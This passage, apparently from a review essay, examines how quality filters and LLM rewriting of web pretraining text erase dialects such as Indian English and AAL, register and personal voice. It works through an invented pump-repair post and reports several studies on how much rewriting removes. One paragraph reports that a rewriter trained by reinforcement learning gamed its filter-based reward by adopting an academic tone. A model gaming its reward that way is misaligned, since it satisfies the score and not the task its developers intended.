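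All three filters gave the reworded pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for NVIDIA's filters rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 percent of pages went from a score of two or less to passing a cutoff of three. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's filter, scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Most pages still failed, so style is far from the only factor. But it can change a filter's decision even when the content stays roughly the same, which the school newspaper study could not show.

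Some of the problem came from the model that assigned the grades. Graduate students who applied the same written criteria to 100 pages scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. The scores of these pages had changed a lot after rewording, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

This experiment still doesn't separate register from variety, because a model that writes like Wikipedia also tends to standardize grammar. Most of the evidence on AAL and filters dates from 2021 and 2025. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a broad review, still cites Dodge and colleagues on racial and linguistic bias in filtering tools.

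English standards of quality have also spread to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with English filters, and trained a classifier to predict those scores from the original text. A model trained on the classifier's selections got 61.6 percent on a test of cultural knowledge, about the same as the 61.4 percent with a multilingual filter that didn't rely on English scores. This is good evidence that the method doesn't damage knowledge about other places, but the tests did not cover dialects, so they don't show whether a model understands how people there talk. Translation could also hide whether the original was in dialect, although the researchers told the translating model to preserve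 style and errors.

Some filters select for a standard variety on purpose. For *AQL-Lite* (2026), Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane wanted to build a model for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in most writing. They trained a classifier to distinguish it from the regional dialects and kept only the standard, which removed 50 billion of 325 billion tokens. Their full set of filters improved the model's test scores by 3.5 points over the same amount of raw web text, but they didn't measure how much of that came from dropping dialect and how much from dropping spam.

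The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) notes that a filter for Dutch might score dialects as "less Dutch" and remove them too readily, so its developers read texts near the cutoff and adjust the cutoff for each collection. This takes work, but it shows that developers can keep dialect if they look for it. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores text by its similarity to Wikipedia and acknowledges that its corpus covers only standard Somali and leaves out Maay Maay, another variety. Its developers also haven't checked the filter against human judgments at scale.

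*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) suggests that web pages with low quality scores can still help train a model, though they are often an inefficient use of limited training. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models learned better from filtered text. But larger models, given enough passes over the data, did best with no filter, even when tested on predicting text from curated corpora. Some even benefited from extra web pages whose words were in random order. Filters save computation for now, and Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering all of Common Crawl could stop helping at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, but this extrapolates from far smaller experiments.

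### From filters to rewriters

Some developers now use filter scores to decide which pages to rewrite. NVIDIA rewrote low-scoring pages for Nemotron-CC. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers scored pages for educational value and rephrased some that fell just short of high quality. In such pipelines, filter audits help predict whose pages will be rewritten. If informal pages score low, the next model is more likely to train only on rewritten versions of what informal writers wrote.

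The test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz is the closest of these audits to rewriting, because it used a model to reword real web pages. It shows that rewording can raise a page's score without adding information, which matters where developers also filter the rewrites. But they measured only the scores, not which dialect forms, jokes or opinions the rewording removed.

We also can't infer how a rewriter will behave from how a filter with the same standard behaves. Two of the filters trained on Wikipedia gave relatively high scores to documents flagged as AAL, so a developer who chose one of them might keep more of those documents, with their grammar unchanged. A model instructed to rewrite those documents as Wikipedia articles may change the grammar, because Wikipedia's articles are in mainstream English.

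## Where do norms enter a rewriting pipeline?

A developer rewriting web text has to decide which documents to rewrite, how to word the prompt and which model to use. The developer then decides whether to check that the rewrites preserve the original meaning, which rewrites to keep, how much natural text to mix in, and which benchmarks to use to compare recipes. A preference for one kind of writing can enter at any of these stages. The prompt is the easiest to inspect because it is in plain English, but it isn't always the source of the preference.

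### Choosing what to rewrite

The choice of source documents determines whose wording the model rewrites. NVIDIA used its Wikipedia-style prompt only on low-scoring pages, whereas Nguyen and colleagues, in their ReWire method, rewrote pages regardless of quality, including those that a quality filter had placed in the top tenth. The originals of these top pages also stay in the corpus, so their writers lose less than writers whose pages the filter rejected.

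### What the prompts ask for

Niklaus and colleagues reprint several other teams' prompts beside their own. In one, NVIDIA asked for a paraphrase of its lower-scoring pages in "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia." That wording comes almost unchanged from the paper on WRAP, an early rephrasing method, and it set the style for about 336 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC.

NVIDIA's Extract Knowledge prompt is more selective. It specifies English "like sentences in textbooks and Wikipedia" and lists the fields to focus on, including law, business, management, engineering, politics and history. Home repair isn't listed, though a rewriter could count it as engineering. The rewriter must also "disregard content that does not contain useful facts or knowledge," which excludes jokes and greetings.

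Another NVIDIA prompt, Distill, tells the rewriter to keep "technical terms, specialized vocabulary, and complex concepts." This explicitly protects an engineer's jargon, but none of these prompts protects regional or community vocabulary.

The ReWire prompt presents each web page as "a draft from an AI Assistant" that was trying to solve a problem. The rewriter must imagine the expert best suited to the task, write out that expert's reasoning, and produce an "improved response." It should be at least as long as the original, with better formatting, deeper reasoning and no "noise or digression." Niklaus and colleagues describe this as rewriting in the voice of the original author, but the prompt contains no such instruction and replaces the author first with a chatbot and then with an expert.

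Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid uniformity by also telling the rewriter in their prompt not to "sound like the same expert for all tasks." But the rewriter handles one document at a time, without access to its other rewrites. The instruction might still help a little, since an imagined plumber and an imagined lawyer may write differently, but both would write as experts.

For FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues prompted a model to change the format of pages. With the tutorial prompt, the model is meant to write numbered steps in a style that "feels didactic and easy to follow," while preserving "all essential information." With the math prompt, it is meant to turn a page's numbers into a word problem with a worked solution, and it may omit the rest of the page.

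Of these prompts, only the Continue prompt from BeyondWeb, a DatologyAI method, asks the model to reproduce the author's style. It has the model carry on a text "in the same style as the original," so the output is new material in that style and doesn't repeat what the author wrote.

### What the rewriter brings with it

None of these prompts mentions dialect or specifies American or British English. A model told to write "high-quality English" has to rely on its training to interpret that phrase, probably mostly on the tuning that taught it to follow instructions.

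Niklaus and colleagues show how much two rewriters can differ under the same prompt. They ran the math prompt 10,000 times on each of several small models. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with the label "Problem:", which the prompt doesn't request. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings, but in a smaller sample only 68 percent of its outputs had a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that SmolLM2 does well as a rewriter because its earlier tuning included rewriting exercises. Whoever wrote those exercises thus had some influence on FinePhrase, probably without intending it.

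These habits involve layout and phrasing rather than dialect, but they are good evidence that a rewriter has habits of its own. Such habits can even override the prompt. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model paraphrase web pages and told it to preserve "the original structure, logic, and depth." The model still tended to shorten the pages into something like summaries and to flatten formatted text into plain paragraphs.

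One ReWire sample is a rewrite of a clumsy promotional piece about surgery without blood transfusions. It adds a closing paragraph that begins "In conclusion" and calls the method "particularly promising." In their prompt, Nguyen and colleagues ask for coherent and detailed reasoning, but not for a conclusion or enthusiasm.

### One post, three prompts

An example makes it easier to tell the prompt's contribution from the rewriter's. The post below and its three rewrites are constructed for illustration, and none of them comes from a real corpus. The writer uses Indian English:

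> Our pump was humming but not starting since Monday. Mechanic was telling new motor is needed, 4,000 rupees. I opened it myself only, and the capacitor was gone. New one cost 120 rupees. Do one thing, check the capacitor first. These repair fellows are simply looting us, no?

"Only" here emphasizes that the writer opened the pump without anyone's help. "Do one thing" is a friendly way to introduce advice, and the final "no?" invites other readers to agree.

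The Wikipedia-style prompt might produce this:

> A water pump that hums but does not start may have a failed capacitor. In one case, a mechanic recommended a new motor for 4,000 rupees, but the owner fixed the pump by replacing the capacitor for 120 rupees. Some owners accuse repair technicians of overcharging.

The FinePhrase tutorial prompt might produce this:

> **How to Fix a Water Pump That Hums but Does Not Start**
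> 1. Disconnect the pump from the power supply.
> 2. Open the motor housing and check the capacitor.
> 3. If the capacitor has failed, replace it with one of the same rating.
> 4. If the pump still does not start, contact a qualified mechanic.

And BeyondWeb's Continue prompt might produce this:

> My neighbour also had same problem last year. He paid for full new motor, what to do. Now I am keeping one spare capacitor at home itself.

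| Prompt | Keeps | Alters | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia style | The fault, the repair and both prices | The grammar; "I" becomes "the owner"; an accusation becomes a report that some people make it | The direct advice and the appeal to other readers |
| Tutorial | The fault and the advice | The grammar; one person's story becomes general instructions | The writer, both prices and the opinion |
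| Continue | Indian English, the first person and the sense of grievance | The story, which now has an invented neighbor | The original post, including how to fix the pump |

The tutorial is arguably the most useful version for someone with a broken pump, and it adds a safety step the writer left out. It also ends with advice to see a mechanic, which is nearly the opposite of what the writer advised.

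Some of these changes follow from the prompts. FinePhrase's prompt requires steps and a didactic tone, so any rewriter that follows it would drop the story. But whether the prices count as "essential information" is up to the rewriter, and this writer's point was the gap between 4,000 and 120 rupees.

The rewriter also introduces the change of grammar in the tutorial. Nothing in the prompt rules out a tutorial in Indian English, which could easily begin, "Do one thing, switch off the mains first." The Wikipedia-style prompt is a less clear case because it sets Wikipedia as the standard for good prose, and few encyclopedia articles include first-person complaints like the one about repairmen looting us. But the task is only to paraphrase, so a rewriter could reasonably keep the first person and the opinion and just make the sentences more formal.

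The Continue version assumes the rewriter is good at Indian English. A weaker one might drift back into mainstream English despite the instruction, or exaggerate the dialect into the kind of caricature Smith and colleagues describe.

Developers could separate the prompt's influence from that of the rewriter's defaults by changing either the prompt or the rewriter and keeping the other the same. Niklaus and colleagues made both kinds of comparison to find the recipe with the best benchmark scores, but they didn't examine grammar or dialect.

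### Checking that the meaning survived

Nguyen and colleagues compared 1,000 web pages with their ReWire versions, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Most rewrites were closer to their source than two random pages are to each other, but less close than Wikipedia-style paraphrases are to their sources. By this measure, putting a text into encyclopedia prose is more faithful than rewriting it with ReWire. That makes sense if faithfulness means keeping the facts, but the pump example shows how much else a rewrite can lose.

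They used the comparison only to describe the rewrites, not to reject any. In one of their low-similarity examples, the rewriter turned machine-made gibberish around the phrase "insert excel into onenote" into a tidy guide to inserting spreadsheets. No author lost anything there, but the rewriter has the same freedom to fill gaps in a short or rambling page that a person wrote.

Yu and Xiong built faithfulness into the rewriter itself. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. Their score, or reward, has four parts:

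- **Quality.** DataMan, a model that grades text from 1 to 5, rates the source and the rewrite. The rewriter earns three points for every grade it gains.
- **Meaning.** The rewriter earns one point if BERTScore, a measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, is at least 0.65.
- **Structure.** It earns one point if another model judges that the layout is the same, for example that a bulleted list is still a list.
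- **Length.** It earns one point if the rewrite is no more than 1.25 times as long as the source.

If DataMan gave the pump post a 3, an exact copy would earn one point each for meaning, structure and length, and none for quality, for a total of three. A version that DataMan graded 4 would earn six points if it also passed the three faithfulness tests. The scoring therefore strongly favors changing the text, but only in ways that raise DataMan's grade.

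None of the four rewards measures language variety or personal voice. The structure test comes closest, because its instructions mention "style," but all their examples concern formatting. The meaning test is pass or fail, so a rewrite that keeps every Indian English expression earns the same point as one that barely reaches 0.65. For each document, the training method compares eight rewrites and favors those that score above the group's average. If all eight pass the three faithfulness tests, DataMan's grade alone determines which ones it favors.

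It is hard to say how DataMan would grade Indian English. Its criteria include "professionalism" and "structural standardization," but also "creativity," "originality" and "grammatical diversity." Yu and Xiong rewarded only the overall grade and didn't test how dialect affects it. They report that paraphrasing was the rewriter's most common operation and can improve writing by "fixing grammatical errors." If the rewriter treated "Mechanic was telling" as an error, changing it would fit this description.

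Their method does protect content well. They broke 30,000 documents into key points and found that the rewrites supported 95 percent of them, with far fewer omissions than under WRAP or ReWire. The pump writer's facts would probably survive, and the opinion might too if it counted as a key point, but the "no?" almost certainly wouldn't count as one.

### ReWire's second gate

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote their pages, then discarded 90 percent of the results. To choose which to keep, they trained a classifier on 400,000 texts, half labeled good and half bad.

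The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The bad examples were random samples of ReWire's own rewrites.

The classifier's bad examples are rewrites, even though the rewrites were supposed to be the improved versions. But the classifier only has to rank rewrites, and it scores each one higher the more it resembles the good examples and the less it resembles a typical rewrite. This could help if the rewriter overuses certain phrases, because those phrases will be common among the bad examples and rewrites full of them should score lower.

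The good examples still determine which texts the classifier scores highly. Reddit explanations can be chatty, so the classifier probably selects more for explaining something helpfully to a stranger than for formality, which a Wikipedia-based filter might favor. A tutorial about the pump would likely score well. The original complaint about repairmen addresses people who already know what repairmen are like, and it resembles neither source of good examples.

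The same good examples also define the DCLM filter, which Nguyen and colleagues used to select their original pages. They therefore filtered the original and rewritten halves of their corpus using the same examples of good text but different examples of bad text.

In a side experiment, Yu and Xiong rewarded the rewriter with the DCLM filter's score instead of DataMan's grade. The rewriter soon learned to get very high scores by adopting an "academic tone," which they treat as cheating. This is surprising because the filter was trained partly on text from a forum for simple explanations, and it suggests that training examples alone are a poor guide to which text a filter will score highly. Yu and Xiong rejected the filter as a reward but still used it to choose which rewrites to keep.

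### Treating each document differently

The methods so far apply one prompt to very different pages. In July 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, proposed choosing a treatment for each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. A small model, the orchestrator, can delete a passage, leave it as it is, or send it for cleaning. There are three kinds of cleaning:

- Noise pruning deletes whole lines, such as menus and advertisements.
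- Surface rectification rewrites a passage to repair problems such as a broken table or scrambled text.
- Pedagogical augmentation expands a passage with explanations and examples.

The orchestrator also writes specific instructions for each rewrite. It deleted or left untouched about 35 percent of passages.

Leaving text alone is the only treatment here that is sure to preserve language variety. Huang and colleagues also restrict the teaching-style expansion to material such as research papers, textbooks and technical documentation. Their instructions exclude "casual blogs," "narrative prose" and "forum discussions," so the pump post would not become a lesson on capacitors.

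The post's treatment might depend on how cleanly its text was extracted from the web page. If the extraction was clean, the orchestrator could leave the post and its Indian English unchanged. If the extraction software had broken lines in the wrong places, the orchestrator could send the post to surface rectification. The prompt for that stage, which Huang and colleagues adapted from RePro, instructs the rewriter to paraphrase the passage "in high-quality and clear English," so the rewriter could correct the grammar as well as the line breaks.

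The instructions for deleting text contain norms too. A larger model graded passages to produce training examples for the orchestrator, and its rubric gives no credit to "short phatic utterances," meaning talk that mainly keeps people in touch. The pump post conveys information and would probably pass, but a reply such as "Same here yaar, all are thieves" might not. Another model checked the pruning, and its instructions list sign-offs such as "<3 Stacy" as legitimate noise. Removing Stacy's name is reasonable if the aim is to teach facts, and may be good for her privacy, but it also removes a small sign that a person wrote the page.

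Huang and colleagues trained DataOrchestra's orchestrator without a reinforcement-learning reward. They ran the proposed treatments and had a model check each rewrite for lost content, factual errors and leftover noise. They retried failed rewrites with corrected instructions up to five times, then trained the orchestrator to imitate the plans that passed. In a manual review, people agreed with the checking model more than 83 percent of the time.

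Variety and voice are not on that checklist either, but one item partly protects them. A rewrite fails if it paraphrases "quoted phrasing" or becomes commentary about the original rather than presenting it. The Wikipedia-style version of the pump post might fail because of phrases like "in one case" and "some owners." A version that corrected the grammar but kept the first person and the accusation would probably pass.

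The check applies only while the orchestrator is learning. When the system processes a corpus, nothing in the pipeline compares each new rewrite with its source.

### What goes in beside the rewrites

Developers rely on mix-in data to supply what rewriting removes. Niklaus and colleagues say that a rewriter fails to reproduce the "rich linguistic diversity" of the web, and they recommend always adding original text. Adding it is probably the best protection language varieties have in current pipelines, because the original text stays in its writers' own words.

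How well the original text protects diversity depends on where it comes from. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with pages that either the DCLM filter or FineWeb-Edu's had rated highly. Yu and Xiong also used the DCLM filter. In these recipes, the text meant to restore diversity has already passed a filter that may have removed much of that diversity. If FineWeb-Edu's filter rejected the pump post for being a forum complaint, the post would appear in the corpus only as a rewrite, if at all.

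Kang and colleagues instead mixed their rephrased text with web pages that had not gone through a quality filter. DataOrchestra leaves some passages untouched, so its output also contains original text. Huang and colleagues credit these passages for its good results without further mixing.

### The tests that pick the winner

Developers settle most of these choices by training small models on each candidate recipe and comparing their benchmark scores, so the choice of benchmarks influences every earlier stage. Niklaus and colleagues used twelve, covering school science, reading comprehension, arithmetic, tables and common sense. They acknowledge that they used only the usual English-language benchmarks, and none of the twelve tests how well a model handles dialect.

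An average over such tests can hide a trade-off. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model on pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter had scored 4 or 5, and another on pages scored 0 or 1. The first did far better on science questions and on average. But the second did better on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation is likely to continue, and on PIQA, which asks about practical physical tasks. Text like the pump post would probably help with such questions. A developer who cared mostly about those two tests might decide that different pages need improving.

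How a team evaluates its models may also affect how much human wording stays in the corpus. Kang and colleagues judged their mixtures by how well a model predicted unseen text from a range of sources, and got the best results with about 30 percent rephrased text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark scores and got the best results with 60 to 80 percent. The two teams also used different prompts and mix-in data, so the evaluations may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model trained on too little human writing will be worse at predicting human text, a weakness that multiple-choice science questions hardly test.

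Faithful rewriting can improve benchmark scores. When Yu and Xiong removed the rewards for preserving meaning, structure and length, the resulting corpus produced a worse model. But when Huang and colleagues used a larger orchestrator, it seemed to put so much weight on preserving the original that the rewriter made only trivial edits. The model trained on those rewrites scored 39.4 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for the smaller orchestrator. The difference is small and their explanation is a conjecture, but they chose the smaller, less conservative orchestrator.

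## What happens to dialect, register and personal voice in a rewrite?

Developers who rewrite web text have published benchmark scores for models trained on the results, but very little about dialect or voice. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked a model to improve or rewrite human writing, then compared the two versions. The prompts mostly resemble requests to a writing assistant. None of the experiments below used a prompt from a corpus pipeline, and none compared a released corpus such as Nemotron-CC with its source documents. They are still relevant to corpora because they show how models rewrite text without instructions about dialect, and most corpus prompts don't mention dialect either.

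### Counting what disappears

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) studied AI rewrites of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, including 539 American texts for comparison. Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters rewrote each text under three prompts, producing 22,350 rewrites.

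To track the losses, they listed 108 expressions typical of the three varieties. Some are vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to move a meeting earlier). Others are grammatical, such as "discuss about," or express politeness and social position, such as "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah." Their measure is the marker erasure rate, the share of a text's markers that are gone after rewriting:

marker erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) ÷ markers in the original

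The invented post about the broken pump has at least three such markers: "myself only," "do one thing" and the final "no?" The Wikipedia-style version drops all three, so its rate is 3 ÷ 3, or 1. A version that kept only "do one thing" would have a rate of 0.67. The rate is undefined for a text with no markers.

When prompted for text that was "more professional & grammatically correct," the models erased 71.5 percent of politeness markers, 56.3 percent of grammatical markers and 37.1 percent of vocabulary markers. Navneet and colleagues had predicted that politeness markers would see the largest loss. Preserving content favors keeping "prepone" over "kindly," which mainly expresses the relationship between writer and reader. The prompt may also have contributed, since a request for professional prose invites changes to how the writer addresses people.

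### Ten percent or 53 percent?

The average erasure rate in the same study was far lower, at 11.6 percent under the "professional" prompt and about 10 percent across all three prompts. But when Navneet and colleagues pooled the markers under the "professional" prompt, the models had erased 1,657 of 3,120, or 53.1 percent.

The most likely explanation is that most of the texts had no markers to lose. According to the paper, every text contained at least one, but it reports only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, or 0.42 per text. Even if the American texts had none, the others would average only 0.66 each. The statistical test comparing the five models uses 7,450 data points, which means it includes all 1,490 texts for each model. The averages therefore seem to include texts without markers, probably counted as having a rate of zero, although the formula leaves their rate undefined.

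If so, roughly 325 texts had any markers, with about two in each, because the average of 11.6 percent is about 22 percent of 53.1 percent. This estimate assumes that texts with many markers lost them at the same rate as texts with few. It is also rough because the published averages disagree slightly with one another.

On this reading, 53 percent is the better estimate of how often the models erase a marker. The differences between models also look larger. Mistral 7B had the highest average rate, 20.5 percent, which would correspond to erasing about 94 percent of markers in the texts that had any. Qwen3-8B's 3.5 percent would correspond to about 16 percent.

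A prompt for better clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the average rate by 29 percent, from 11.6 to 8.2 percent. A prompt for clarity and grammar alone lowered it to 9.3 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from dropping the request for professional prose, and the rest from the words about preserving voice. The whole effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, though texts without markers would have diluted it. By the same rescaling as before, the models would still have erased about 38 percent of markers under the preservation prompt.

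Some of the surviving markers may have lost their meaning. With Mistral 7B, the preservation prompt raised what Navneet and colleagues call "false preservation" from 8 to 23 percent. In these cases, a word like "kindly" stays, but the deference it expressed is gone. The researchers made this subtle judgment using pattern matching and another language model, without a formal evaluation by speakers of the three varieties. Forcing the model to copy the marked expressions worked better on a subset of 200 texts, reducing erasure by 47 percent.

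### Do models correct African American Language?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) offers less direct evidence on African American Language (AAL) than its title suggests. The researchers took 17,479 tweets that an earlier project had identified as AAL and had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into mainstream English. They split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation, then measured how predictable each continuation was to six open models. After an AAL opening, the mainstream continuation was, on average, more predictable than the AAL one for all six models.

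The results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose between mainstream and AAL continuations. After an AAL opening, Phi-4 chose the mainstream continuation 59.9 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma 3 chose the AAL continuation 63.4 percent of the time. Gemma 3's result may not be stable, because on a separate set of 2,000 pairs it chose AAL only 42.9 percent of the time.

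The preference for mainstream English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody" and weaker with markers of aspect, which include habitual "be." The tenant's "be raising" may therefore be at less risk than a double negative, though still at risk.

But the tested models didn't rewrite anything. A model that assigns higher probability to mainstream English may well drift toward it when rewriting, but it can also copy the source sentence from its input. Another weakness is that people wrote the AAL tweets, while a model wrote the mainstream versions. Language models generally assign higher probability to machine-written text, so part of the preference may be for machine prose.

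Paired dialect texts have caused problems before. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a dataset that earlier researchers had used to test models for prejudice against AAL speakers. The dataset pairs AAL tweets with mainstream versions written by crowdworkers. Their instructions described standard English as the language of formal settings and required them to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. One worker changed "swerve" to "I would request you that you stop."

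The instructions also said to keep nearly all swear words, but in more than 10 percent of pairs the AAL tweet contained more swearing than its translation. The pairs therefore differ in formality and profanity as well as dialect. If a model treats the two versions differently, a researcher can't tell which difference was the cause.

The 2026 pairs draw on the same larger collection of tweets. Three native AAL speakers checked 2,000 of them for meaning, sentiment and naturalness but not for formality, so these pairs may not separate grammar from register either.

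### Why similarity scores stay high

Developers usually check whether a rewrite preserved the meaning by comparing the embeddings of the two texts, as Nguyen and colleagues did for ReWire. An embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

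Developers typically train embedding models to give paraphrases similar vectors, so a good model should place "kindly do the needful" close to "please complete the task." Each vector also summarizes a whole text, so replacing a few words in a long email hardly changes the vector.

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) showed that some embeddings depend little on the form of a text. They used two models to identify who had written each text, before and after shuffling the words at random. With MiniLM, a widely used embedding model, accuracy barely changed, from 38.5 to 36.0 percent. With LUAR, a model built to recognize authors, it fell from 71.0 to 20.5 percent. If shuffling all the words makes so little difference to MiniLM, losing one habitual "be" will hardly affect it, even where the loss changes what the sentence says happened.

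In the study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, the five models ranked in the same order for markers erased and for similarity score. Mistral 7B erased the most markers and had the highest similarity score, 0.857, while Qwen3-8B erased the fewest and had the lowest, 0.589. A developer who chose the rewriter with the highest similarity score would therefore have chosen the one that erased the most markers.

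Qwen3-8B's low similarity score makes the reason for its good result on keeping markers unclear. Adding comments that quoted the original, for example, would have kept more markers while lowering the similarity score. Navneet and colleagues instead suggest that the model's training included more varieties of English.

They also found that erasure accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in similarity, and concluded that there is no trade-off between preserving identity and preserving meaning. They may be right, but this figure is weak evidence, because we would expect the same result if the similarity score was barely sensitive to the markers and whatever meaning they carry.

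### British authors become harder to spot

Even fluent academic English can contain traces of a writer's background, such as how often the writer uses "the." In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two classifiers to detect such traces in the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, using eight labels: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

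They then had three models rewrite 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts, using prompts that ranged from proofreading to meeting the standard of a "high-quality academic publication." No classifier judged abstracts that its own base model had rewritten. The classifiers did worse on the rewrites in every case. For papers up to 2015, one classifier's F1 score, which combines how much of each group it finds with how often its labels are right, dropped from 0.73 to between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the rewriter.

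In the older papers, that classifier recognized 56 percent of British abstracts as British before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11 percent afterward. Recognition fell in all 12 combinations of rewriter, classifier and period. Spelling could explain part of the drop, since changing "colour" to "color" removes an obvious clue.

In the same test, recognition of American abstracts rose from 70 to 77 percent, which Utami and Sasano take as a sign that rewriting pushes texts toward American English. But it rose in only five of the 12 combinations, and a classifier can also recognize more American abstracts just by labeling more abstracts American. Their figures imply that the classifier labeled about 58 of the 400 older abstracts as American before rewriting and about 114 afterward, although only 50 were.

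The classifier also labeled more abstracts as Korean, about 86 instead of 47. Among papers from 2023 to 2025, it labeled about 168 of the 400 rewritten abstracts as Korean and about 97 as American. The classifier probably lost the traces it relied on and defaulted to a few labels, since rewriting presumably didn't make French and German authors sound Korean.

The British result is therefore solid evidence that rewriting hides something, but the move toward American English is less certain. The researchers had to infer authors' backgrounds from names and institutions. Both classifiers were trained on unrewritten abstracts, so one trained on rewritten abstracts might find traces they missed.

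### From talking to reporting

Linguists often describe register using Douglas Biber's method of grouping language features that tend to occur together. Pronouns, questions and contractions are typical of "involved" writing, which sounds like one person talking to another, while nouns and long words are typical of "informational" writing. The pump post is strongly involved, and its Wikipedia-style version is informational.

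Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, used the source material most like a pretraining corpus: 9,691 web documents in 47 registers, from personal blogs to legal terms. The rewriting was meant to protect privacy, however, not to improve quality. Two small, older models rewrote the documents, with a controlled amount of randomness in their word choices to help conceal private information. Both made the text more informational, and personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place became rarer.

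The randomness caused some of this, but probably not all. One of the models, a version of GPT-2 trained to paraphrase, stayed far from the original style even when Arnold greatly reduced the randomness. Arnold suspects it was reproducing the style of the paraphrases it was trained on. The other model replaced words one at a time within the existing sentences, and its shift toward informational prose was about half as large.

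Asking a model to match the original style doesn't always prevent this. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of various texts to continue. They told the instruction-tuned models to keep the same manner and style, much as BeyondWeb's Continue prompt does. Human writing becomes more informational as a text goes on, so the researchers compared each continuation with what the author wrote next. Most models still produced more informational prose than the author had. Some matched the original style closely, so a developer who uses such a prompt may be able to avoid much of the problem by choosing one of them.

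### Personal stories

The most detailed evidence on personal voice comes from a study of newer and much stronger models. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit, Facebook confessions and transcribed oral histories. One prompt asked each model to improve the story, another to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone," and a third just to rewrite it.

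van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, and under the plain "improve" prompt all 13 moved in the same direction in all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53 percent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. In one story about a breakup, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying."

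The more a text resembled speech, the more it tended to change. Contractions fell most in the oral histories, less in the Reddit posts and hardly at all in a set of more formal recollections. If this holds for web text, forum posts will change more than news articles, even under the same prompt.

The prompt that contained only "Please rewrite the following story" is probably the closest in any of these experiments to a corpus developer's request for a paraphrase. It changed the stories about as much as the request to improve them did. The average change across features was 1.16 standard deviations for the plain rewrite and 1.11 for the improvement request, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. These models therefore make a story more polished even when the prompt doesn't ask for better prose. An instruction to write like Wikipedia would probably change the stories further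 in the same direction, but van Nuenen didn't test one.

Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third, to 0.76. It largely stopped the loss of contractions but did little to preserve first-person pronouns and common function words such as "the" and "of." The rewrites still described events with more hindsight than the originals, a change of stance as well as style. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

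Sometimes the voice prompt made a model add more. One narrator had noticed that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash," and wrote, "I became worried." Claude's version has "Something inside me shifted," followed by "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers," in a voice that isn't the narrator's.

### Can the author still be recognized?

Malik and Awan tested whether software could still identify the author of a rewritten text. They trained LUAR and a simpler classifier on authors' earlier writing, then had a model rewrite other texts by the same people for clarity and professionalism. The rewriter, Qwen2.5, had only 1.5 billion parameters, about the same as the one that produced FinePhrase. LUAR's results were:

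| Texts | Possible authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

Malik and Awan call the drop in accuracy the Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER), an idiolect being one person's way of using language. Navneet and colleagues also use the abbreviation IER, but for "Identity Erasure Rate," their name for the marker erasure rate. For the blogs, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 15.0 percent, so Malik and Awan's IER is 66.5 percentage points. This figure measures lost accuracy, not the share of the text's features that disappeared, so it can't be compared with the 71.5 percent of politeness markers that models erased in Navneet and colleagues' study.

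The news articles are an exception because each journalist covered a particular subject, which still identified them after the style had changed. The simpler classifier, which uses words and short strings of characters, lost 10 points on the same articles. A test on subject-specific writing could therefore make a rewriter seem to change style much less than it does.

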